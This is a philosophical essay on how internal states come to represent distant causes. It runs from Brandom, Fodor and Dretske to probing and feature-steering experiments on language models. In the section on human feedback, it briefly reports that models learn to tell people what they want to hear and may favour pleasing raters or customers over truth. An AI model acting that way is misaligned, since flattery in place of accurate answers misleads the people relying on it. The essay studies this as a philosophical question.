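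Longer sentences don't settle whether Robinson is thinking about bananas or about stimulations from bananas. A banana can be ripe and a stimulation cannot, but we can reinterpret "is ripe" as "is a stimulation originating from a ripe thing", and do the same for every other predicate. "The common cause of Friday's response and mine" then refers to a stimulation as well. Simplicity doesn't favor bananas either, because Robinson's brain and behavior are the same on both interpretations, so neither requires him to do anything more complicated.

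Montminy claims that whenever there is a banana, there is also a stimulation originating from it. This is one weak point, because a banana inside a block of concrete is disposed to stimulate people's senses but may never do so. The new content also loses much of what made the nearest stimulus attractive, because it mentions bananas. A theory that led to this content would already have explained how Robinson's words could be wrong about what was in front of him. Montminy concludes only that the choice between bananas and stimulations is indeterminate, and does not think this prevents Robinson from having thoughts.

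### The parrot and the physicist

Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* presents an account, based on Wilfrid Sellars's work, in which observing that something is red requires two abilities. The observer must respond reliably to red things and know how to use the claim "that's red" in reasoning.

A parrot could learn to make the noise "that's red" exactly when a person would say it. Iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, by rusting in some and not in others, and Brandom counts thermostats and land mines as "merely irritable devices". The parrot does not grasp what follows from its noise. It does not treat "red" as implying "colored", as following from "scarlet" or as excluding "green". A person who says "that's red" commits herself to further claims, and other people can ask for her reasons. According to Brandom, she would not be applying a concept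 otherwise.

This leads to an answer to the distality problem. Brandom illustrates the problem with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a sealed container of vapor in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist has learned to report a mu meson, a subatomic particle, when she sees a trail with a distinctive hook. She does this without first noticing the trail and inferring a particle from it, just as most people report a chair without inferring it from patches of color. The particle, the trail and the image on her retina all precede her report and reliably occur together, so causal facts alone do not settle which of them she has reported.

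But the physicist accepts that if there was a mu meson, there was something much smaller than a finger. This does not follow from a hooked trail or an image on her retina. Her report is about a particle because it has the consequences of a claim about a particle. If something other than a mu meson made the hooked trail, her report is false, even though the trail was there and her eyes were working perfectly.

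If a colleague challenges her, the physicist may retreat to saying there was a hooked trail. Brandom grants that this claim is safer, since she is more reliable about trails than about mesons. He points out elsewhere that nearer links in the causal chain generally correlate better with a response. Here, though, that is only a reason to be cautious about reporting mesons, not a reason to treat the trail as the content.

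### Why the report is not about a disjunction

The same reasoning can exclude the disjunctive stimulus. Suppose a speaker says "snake" when she sees a snake (S1) or hears one (S2). If "snake" meant "S1 or S2", she would contradict herself by saying that there was a snake under the floor that nobody could see or hear. People find this coherent, and may ask how the snake got in. They also infer that a snake is an animal and that it will need food, neither of which follows from "S1 or S2". The disjunction may correlate with her response more reliably than snakes do, but she doesn't reason as if the word meant the disjunction.

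According to Sellars, someone who says how a thing merely looks is withholding endorsement of a claim about that thing, not reporting a proximal stimulus. Brandom discusses Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop. After the shop installs electric lights, John often calls a tie green indoors and then discovers outside that it is blue. He learns to say "it looks green" instead. He still has the tendency to say "it's green", but he does not endorse the claim because he knows that he misjudges colors under the lights. He is not making a new report about something closer to him than the tie, such as a green appearance. Only someone who can already talk about green things can use "looks green" in this way.

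This distinguishes John from the thermostat. A person holding an ice cube can feel the cold without concluding anything about the room, whereas the thermostat can only respond to ice on its strip as it would to a cold room.

### Does applying a concept drop out?

Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Brandom's Burdens*, object that this approach leaves out half of what it is to have a concept. Having the concept of a dog involves both inferring that dogs are animals and being able to apply the concept to dogs. They say that in Brandom's theory the applying "more or less drops out in favor of the inferring part". They think that good inferences are those that preserve truth, and that truth depends on how words relate to the world, so any theory of meaning must include that relation.

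This goes too far as a description of Brandom's view of observation. The physicist can report mesons only because she responds reliably when they are present, and Brandom holds that inferences would be empty if no words were used to make such reports. But her response doesn't settle whether she is reporting the particle or the trail, since it occurs reliably with both. Her inferences have to settle that, and an inference leads only from one claim to another. "Smaller than a finger" helps show that she is talking about a particle only if "finger" refers to fingers and not to some stimulation that fingers produce.

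Montminy's reinterpretation changes every word at once, as we did with "banana" and "ripe", so the physicist's claims keep all their logical connections with one another. "It is smaller than a finger" becomes a claim about a stimulation originating from something smaller than a finger, and it still follows from her report. Inferential role therefore distinguishes "mu meson" from "hooked trail" within her language, but it does not show that the language as a whole is about distant things.

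An inferentialist could reply that there is nothing left to show, because two interpretations that agree about every inference and every occasion on which a claim is correct may be two descriptions of the same content. This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the theory has achieved. The theory excludes the ordinary disjunctive stimulus, because different things follow from it, but instead of choosing between bananas and stimulations from bananas, it denies that this choice is a further question.

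Fodor and Lepore also ask which inferences give a concept its content. The usual answer is those that are valid because of what the words mean, but Brandom cannot give this answer without circularity, because he explains meaning in terms of inference. Brandom includes inferences that depend on how the world is, such as expecting thunder after lightning. Fodor and Lepore reply that this inference is good because of the laws of meteorology, not the rules of language. They say that if having a concept required knowing every good inference of this kind, only God would have any concepts.

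Physicists now call the mu meson the muon and no longer class it as a meson, because it does not interact through the strong nuclear force. Some of what they once inferred from "there is a mu meson" was therefore false, yet they had surely been reporting the same particle all along. Brandom answers that concepts are norms, which can bind a speaker who does not know everything they require. A metallurgist has mastered more of the inferences involving tellurium than most people have, but other people can still use the same concept. Fodor and Lepore object that this only replaces the question of which inferences matter with the question of which norms do.

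I doubt we need a complete answer to this to solve the distality problem. To distinguish a claim about a particle from a claim about a trail, we need only a few inferences that hold for one and not the other, and there are many that no physicist has had to revise.

### Must there be other speakers?

Brandom's account is also social. On his account, whether someone's words amount to a claim depends partly on whether other people hold her responsible for it. People generally don't take a two-year-old who says the house is on fire to be claiming that it is, but if a five-year-old says so, they ask her how she knows and what they should do. Brandom compares the question of how much a child must understand to the question of how old someone must be to sign a mortgage. Some 17-year-olds understand the commitment better than some 22-year-olds, but a community still has to decide whom it will hold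 to a signature.

As Briscoe explains, Brandom also uses the relation between speakers to account for objectivity. Suppose Mary says that a mysterious stranger stole some candlesticks. Her listener knows that the stranger is Detective Shade in disguise, so he can say that Mary believes, of Detective Shade, that he stole them. The listener attributes this belief to Mary without endorsing it. Brandom holds that people understand the difference between what someone takes to be true and what is true by keeping track of which claims they only attribute to others and which they also endorse.

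Briscoe answers that one person can do this alone. Mary may later discover who the stranger was and reject her own earlier belief. Someone working in a library may think that his dog can wait for its walk, then remember that it has soiled the carpet before and hurry home. In both cases a person considers a claim without endorsing it, and Briscoe argues that Brandom gives no reason to think people can do this only because they first did it with others. *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence* similarly objects that Brandom describes minds only from the outside and leaves out the first-person point of view.

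Brandom has a partial reply in his criticism of John McDowell, whose view of perception Briscoe defends. Brandom regards it as an individualist assumption that the person who makes a justified judgment must also be able to cite what justifies it. A listener who knows a reliable observer's record can say why she should be trusted, even if the observer herself cannot. This explains how justification can be shared between people, but it does not show that the man in the library needs anyone else to realize he was wrong. If Briscoe is right, however, the answer to the distality problem can still work without the social requirement. It depends on the physicist treating her report as a claim about a particle when she reasons, which she could presumably do alone.

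### Animals, infants and feedback

The requirement of inference is harder to give up, but it seems to imply that the mental states of animals and infants have no content. Ludwig discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that barks up the wrong tree because it mistakenly thinks a squirrel is there. No other explanation of the barking seems better. Davidson doubted that an animal without language could have beliefs, since the words we use to describe beliefs draw distinctions that the animal may not make. Ludwig replies that several descriptions may fit the dog's thoughts equally well, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius both fit the same temperatures. The dog's belief would then still have content, though the content would be inexact.

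Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, a kind of awareness that animals have, from *sapience*, which requires concepts. Briscoe notes that Brandom uses "belief*", with an asterisk, for the belief-like states we can attribute to animals because they respond reliably to their surroundings. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom draws a related distinction between two kinds of *intentionality*, or directedness at things. *Discursive* intentionality is the use of concepts in claims and reasoning. *Practical* intentionality is the skillful handling of things, in which a creature acts, perceives the result and adjusts its next action. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes Carl Sachs's proposal to fill the same gap with a bodily kind of intentionality, whose norms lie in habits of perception.

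Practical intentionality lets us say that a dog is chasing a squirrel and not merely reacting to light. When the squirrel changes direction, so does the dog, and the chase ends when the dog catches it. But the same feedback passes through the dog's eyes, so we could also say that the dog is keeping a certain kind of image centered on its retina. To choose the squirrel as the content, we would have to add that the dog's behavior is for catching squirrels, the sort of fact Millikan and Shea use.

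A thermostat also regulates itself by feedback, but the furnace steadies the strip's temperature as well as the room's, so feedback does not favor one over the other. Inferential role cannot help either, because the thermostat makes no inferences. Brandom's approach does not settle whether the closed contact has the strip or the room as original content, because under that approach closing the contact does not count as applying a concept.

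Brandom's account explains how the thermostat's contact can have derived content. He says that a parrot's noise may mean something to people who draw conclusions from it, as they do from instrument readings, even though it means nothing to the parrot. A householder who hears the furnace start may conclude that the room is cold and that the baby needs a blanket. A technician testing the switch with ice, like the mechanic testing the coin detector with blanks, concludes instead that the strip has cooled and the switch works.

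## Artificial systems: sensors, neural networks and language models

An engineer decides what a thermostat's contact is for, which gives the contact derived content. A *neural network* is a program built from many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called *weights*. Its developers choose a task and a procedure for adjusting the weights, but they don't decide what each internal state is for, and researchers have to discover afterwards which states the network uses to perform the task. If training can give such a state a function, as learning did for the rat's state in Dretske's theory, the state may have content that does not come from anyone's purposes. We would then have to ask which link in the causal chain that content concerns.

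### A detector trained on photographs

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss a network called StopSignDetector, which makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Its developers start with one pile of photographs that show stop signs and another of photographs that do not, and they adjust the weights until the light blinks only for the first pile. This ensures that the network responds to some property S that most photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S may be a relation among so many pixel values that no human language could express it. S is the proximal stimulus, and the sign beside the road is the distal cause.

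The sign and S do not always occur together. A few pieces of colored tape on an object, or pixel changes too faint for people to notice, can make a usually accurate image classification network fail badly. We could say that the network has missed a stop sign, or that it has correctly registered the absence of S. We had the same choice about the thermostat with ice on its strip. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling the result a misclassification assumes that the network was detecting stop signs.

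There is some reason to assume that the light represents stop signs rather than S. The people who sorted the photographs did so by whether they showed a stop sign, and did not know about S. The training procedure changed the weights whenever the light disagreed with their sorting, so the corrections depended on stop signs. S is whatever the network happened to use to match that sorting. But this reason relies on what the sorters had in mind, much as the thermostat's content relied on what the engineer wanted.

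### From the world to a token

A *language model* is a neural network that receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises each list through many layers, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The resulting patterns of numbers are the model's *activations*, the states whose content is in question here. Unlike the weights, they last only while the model processes a particular text.

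Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Poland. The tokens of the question trigger an activation, but which activation they trigger depends on the weights, which depend on the training text. Many writers of that text put "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is" because Warsaw is the capital. In Dretske's terms, the question is the triggering cause of the activation, and the city is among its structuring causes because it influenced the weights through what people wrote.

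The activation might represent a condition in the world, that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, or a pattern of tokens, that the text so far is the kind "Warsaw" usually follows. The pattern of tokens is the proximal stimulus because the city can affect the activation only through tokens, whether in training or in the question. If the Polish government moved to Kraków, nothing in the model would change until someone gave it new text. The tokens screen off the city from the activation, as the strip's temperature screened off the room's temperature from the contact.

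Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded from a thought experiment that a system limited to text cannot connect the text to the things it describes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells the thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts in and answers one of the islanders. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller hold that it has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts.

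Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the causal chain from cats to the model is just long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing causes the model's activations. This is true, but it shows only that cats are a candidate for what the activations represent, as the room was for the thermostat. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. But a hypothesis about coconuts already represents coconuts, so their suggestion describes what the octopus might achieve without explaining how any of its states came to be about coconuts.

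Williams notes that the long chain is also weak because people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. The word "coconut" is therefore a much worse sign of a coconut than a cold strip is of a cold room. This is less of a problem for lasting facts, such as which city is a capital, because most writers who mention them get them right.

### Reading a state and changing it

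To find out what information an activation carries, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the activation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states whose information the system uses. The retina's output, for example, carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process it further before that information is easy to extract. A simple probe can show that information is present in a usable form. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the network's behavior changes accordingly.

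A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, did both. The researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a board. Their probes guessed from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. But the activations might have merely recorded the moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from them. So the researchers altered the activations until the probes read a square as a different color. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

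The network therefore uses the states that the probes found. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the states track the position rather than any one sequence, which resembles Dretske's case of several chains leading to one state. But the moves also determine the position, so the disjunction of token patterns that leave a square black is true exactly when "this square is black" is true. The impossible boards do not settle which of these two contents a state has. Each square has its own state, and a critic can give each state its own list of sequences. An impossible board then corresponds to a set of lists that no single game could satisfy.

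Places and dates are a better test, because a city's location does not depend on what people write about it. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used simple probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained on text. Williams reports that Yida Chen and colleagues then changed activations of this kind in two other models. When the input mentioned Tokyo, for instance, they pushed the activation toward or away from the one a probe associated with Tokyo's actual coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the country a city was in, and pushing it closer helped slightly.

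This shows that the models use the activations, but not that the activations represent locations. Bending a thermostat's strip by hand will light the furnace whether the strip represents the room's temperature or its own. Similarly, changing Tokyo's activation could make the answer wrong whether the activation tracks where cities are or which place names tend to appear together in text. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues did not compare these two explanations.

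### One subject in several wordings

Dretske's argument requires a single internal state that different stimuli can produce. In a language model, the natural candidate is a state that stays the same when the wording or language of the input changes.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for such states in four language models. They chose seven relations, such as those between a word and its opposite or a cause and its effect, and illustrated each with examples in three formats: English lists, lists in another language, and English multiple-choice questions, for a total of 1,050 prompts. They then studied the models' *attention heads*, the components that carry information between tokens.

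To find the heads that drive the answers, they scrambled a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. To find the heads that respond to a relation regardless of format, they looked for outputs that were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation. In every model, the top five heads from the two searches did not overlap, and the top 20 had at most four in common.

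The researchers next added the outputs of the best heads from each search and inserted the sum into a model as it processed a new prompt. One prompt mixed examples of opposites and of translation into French, and ended with "salty". Without the insertion, the model favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. The table shows which token's probability rose by the most percentage points when they inserted a sum taken from prompts about opposites.

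| Format of the prompts about opposites | Using heads that drive answers | Using heads that respond to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French list | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The heads that respond to the relation come close to what Dretske needed. Their combined output has much the same effect whichever format it came from, so it does not seem to indicate any one format. The heads that most influence the answers carry information about both the format and the relation, so they are more like the thermostat's separate sensors.

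However, the chains from the three formats meet in the relation between a word and its opposite, which is not far outside language. Every example also reached the model as tokens, so "a list of opposites in English, or one in French, or a multiple-choice question about opposites" describes the cases at least as well as "opposites" does. A critic could extend that description to any wording the model can handle, or could offer "a text that training has led the model to treat like these", just as the critic of Garson's repair offered "a stimulus that the association mechanism has recruited".

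Other experiments have tried to change what a model's answer is about directly, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses the model's activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large set. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes suppressing the group of features associated with the concept in a question and strengthening the group for a different concept. On average, the model then answered as if the question had been about the second concept between 48 and 96 percent of the time. The rate was lower for some verbs, at 20 percent for "sink" and 6 percent for "possess".

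*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports a clearer failure. The researchers picked out features associated with particular languages and checked by hand that text in those languages activated them. They then removed the features for one language and added those for another, but none of the features switched the language of the model's output. This held for autoencoders of two sizes and at two strengths of intervention. A feature can thus indicate a language without controlling which language the model writes in.

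In the successful cases, changing the features shows that they affect the answer. This is not evidence that the features represent a subject in the world rather than a pattern of words, because a feature that tracked only how people write about the subject would produce the same text.

Other research compares whole models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that large models of text and of images come to arrange the same items in similar patterns because both approximate one reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite Fodor's disjunction problem and reply that such similarities cannot settle what any state represents. They also describe a 2026 study which found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. When the researchers corrected for this, many of the reported similarities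 disappeared, though some local ones remained. Even a genuine similarity would not solve the distality problem, just as hanging a second thermostat in the room did not.

### What training selects for

Since the experiments do not settle which candidate a state represents, several philosophers appeal to the model's history. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training, which keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors, with natural selection, which keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas the training procedure calculates which changes will reduce the error, but they argue that this difference does not affect whether the result has a function. That seems right, since Dretske's rat did not acquire its functions through random mutation either.

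It is harder to say what the function is. In the main stage of training, *pre-training*, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The standard measure of its error is

error = −log Pr(actual next token | preceding tokens).

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), whether the completed sentence is true or false. To illustrate the consequence, Williams supposes that Poland's capital officially moves to Kraków, but few people have heard and most still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but still the right answer if its task is to predict text.

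Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees with Patrick Butlin's earlier argument that pre-training doesn't give a model any function that involves the world. Grindrod imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. It would presumably learn to predict that language just as well. This is a strong argument. The magnetic bacteria spread only because their magnets led them to water low in oxygen, but a text predictor would have succeeded even if its text had no connection to the world.

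Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. The frog's case lends this some support, since natural selection ultimately favors reproduction, yet the state that makes the frog snap represents flies. Williams gives the example of a model imitating someone who is bad at geography, which might use the actual capital to predict a wrong answer, by starting from the truth and adjusting away from it.

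But a model could predict text equally well by tracking facts about writers. Tracking what physicists write is enough to predict a physics textbook, and the model could imitate a person who is bad at geography by starting from what well-informed people write. Under Shea's test, we should choose the correlation that explains success without relying on another correlation. For a model that only predicts text, success means getting the next token right. A state's correlation with what writers write about Poland's capital explains this directly, while its correlation with the capital itself explains it only if we add that writers usually know what the capital is.

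If pre-training gives an activation any function, it is more plausibly to indicate how the text will continue than to indicate that a certain string has just arrived, because the model is trained to predict the tokens that come next, not the ones it has already received. So the reasoning that counts against the city as the content also counts against the proximal stimulus.

Most chatbots go through a further stage of training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these preferences to train a *reward model* that scores answers. They then use the scores to adjust the language model's weights. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the internal states of language models can be about the world if they meet two conditions drawn from teleosemantics. As Grindrod explains, the states must have a causal or informational link with the thing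 represented and a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think human feedback can supply such a function, because people may reward answers for being true. They suggest that examples in a prompt can also set a standard of correctness, and that a model may learn the standards of a game from records of play. Williams likewise holds that feedback selects against false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent.

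Grindrod finds it odd that such a small stage of training could determine whether a model has content, when models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without that stage. But what a system's performance is for is distinct from how well it performs. For example, moving Dennett's coin detector to Panama changed what it was for but not how well it worked.

A more serious worry is that feedback has a distality problem of its own. In Williams's example, raters who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". Training directly favors a high score from the reward model. That score depends on what raters prefer, and their preferences depend only partly on what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that models learn to tell people what they want to hear. A defender can answer that selection always works through imperfect intermediaries, and that the truth of many answers helps to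 explain why raters preferred them. That makes truth part of the explanation, but pleasing the raters is still part of it too.

Cappelen and Dever consider three possible sources of a system's purposes: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own survival, and the goals of the people and the system together. They do not choose between these. The choice matters, because a model might survive by pleasing its customers even if its designers wanted it to tell the truth. Cappelen and Dever insist that inspecting a system's internal computations will never reveal its content, because that content depends on external factors. If they are right, we can intervene on features to learn which states need a content, but something outside the model has to determine what that content is.

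### Matching the world or matching the text

Williams considers whether the arrangement of a model's states could settle which causes they represent. In a *structural correspondence*, relations among internal states mirror relations among external things, as O'Brien saw with the strip's curvatures and temperatures. In 2021, for example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that in models trained only on text, the activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" form a pattern that modestly matches the similarities among the colors.

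Such matches are too common to establish content. The distances among states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances among some asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence, meaning that its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states and its success must depend on how well those relations match the ones among the things represented.

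There is some evidence of the required sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model answering a question about Poland's capital adds a particular list of numbers to its activation, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model was processing "China" or "Somalia" pushed the output toward "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

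It is less clear whether the model succeeds by matching the world, because people's use of color words and city names has a structure that matches the world's. To test which structure explains the model's success, Williams proposes adjusting a layer of the model to correspond more closely either to the real pairs of countries and capitals or to the pairs of names that most often appear together, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. The pairs sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

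This is a good test of whether the model relies on crude word association, but a stronger rival is the whole pattern of what writers put in each context. Writers put "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" even if they mention Sydney more often. This pattern is related to simple word association roughly as the disjunction D was to sensor 1. Matching it perfectly is the best a model can do if success means predicting text, but if success means giving true answers, matching the facts is better wherever most writers are wrong. Williams recognizes that the two standards could lead to different conclusions. The test therefore cannot settle what the model represents until we have decided what the model is for.

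### What the words mean

Grindrod proposes examining the words a model produces instead of its internal states. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a community associates a body of information with each name. *Producers* deal directly with the thing named and can add to this information, while *consumers* use the name by drawing on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use.

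Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Millikan's account of language, on which people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used it, because the sentence's usefulness does not explain the ant's path. A language model produces a word because of how people have used it, so on this account the model's words belong to the same history as people's words.

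This is a plausible account of what the output represents. If the capital has moved, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is false when a model produces it, however well it continues the text. But the account does not explain what the model's activations represent. If a thermostat displayed the words "the room is cold" whenever its contact closed, the words would be about the room because of what they mean in English, and we could still ask whether the strip represented the room or itself.

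*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that Brandom's account of content as inferential role suits language models because it does not require them to represent an external world. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that predicting text is enough to teach a model a network of concepts organized much like people's.

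The approach works better for language models than for the thermostat, which makes no inferences. If Warsaw is the capital of Poland, then some city is the seat of the Polish government. That does not follow from the claim that "Warsaw" usually comes next in a certain kind of sentence. A model that reliably infers the seat of government from the capital, and does not confuse facts about the city with facts about its name, is using "Warsaw" as a word for a city, much as Brandom's physicist was reporting a particle and not its trail.

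But Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth for a language model is a matter of consensus, which human feedback helps to establish. In the Kraków example, this would seem to make "Warsaw" true as long as most people believed it. Brandom's own account distinguishes what people take to be true from what is true, and an inferentialist account of language models needs the same distinction to allow for errors that everyone shares.

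Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that reference to the world does not show that a model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference would then achieve. One answer is that the model's states could be wrong in a way that does not depend on what anyone writes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, doubts that any theory can deliver this, because every account of the connection between a state and the world is only a further description in language. This asks too much of a theory. A theory can describe the connection correctly without creating it, just as an account of how a bacterium finds water low in oxygen can be correct without guiding the bacterium there.

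### Cameras, robot bodies and continued learning

In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023 language models have begun to handle more kinds of input and are more often part of systems that use tools. These changes affect the arguments in different ways.

A camera gives a language model another input channel besides text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that process pictures and text together, so that a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" lead to similar activations. Because either can produce such an activation, it indicates neither the photograph alone nor the word alone, as Dretske's argument requires. But the disjunction "these pixels or those tokens" remains a candidate for what it represents. The channels are also less alike than the kangaroo rat's eyes and ears, because a photograph usually shows a cat that was in front of the camera,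 while the word often occurs with no cat nearby. Still, a camera lets the model make a new kind of mistake, such as describing a cushion in front of it as a cat, which no survey of what people write would reveal.

Giving a system a body changes what counts as success. Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model directs a robot. Told that someone has spilled a drink, the robot can find a sponge and wipe up the spill. If the state that guides its gripper occurs when there is no sponge, the robot fails, even if the image looks like a sponge. On Shea's approach, this favors the sponge over the image as what the state represents, provided that cleaning up the spill is one of the robot's functions. Its designers can give it that function, but the content would then be derived. If the robot's training rewarded it only when the spill was gone, the function could come from the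 training, and the reward would depend on the result rather than on a rater's beliefs about it.

Continued learning matters to Dretske's reply to the disjunctive stimulus. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the token patterns that can produce a given activation, however many there are, are also fixed, just as the stimuli are fixed for the thermostat with two sensors. A model that kept learning could add new patterns, but if it learned only from text, it would have to judge a new phrase by whether it appeared with the old ones, as the rat learned to associate lavender with a rubber snake. A robot that began to find sponges by their smell could also check the smell by whether it led to something that soaked up the spill.
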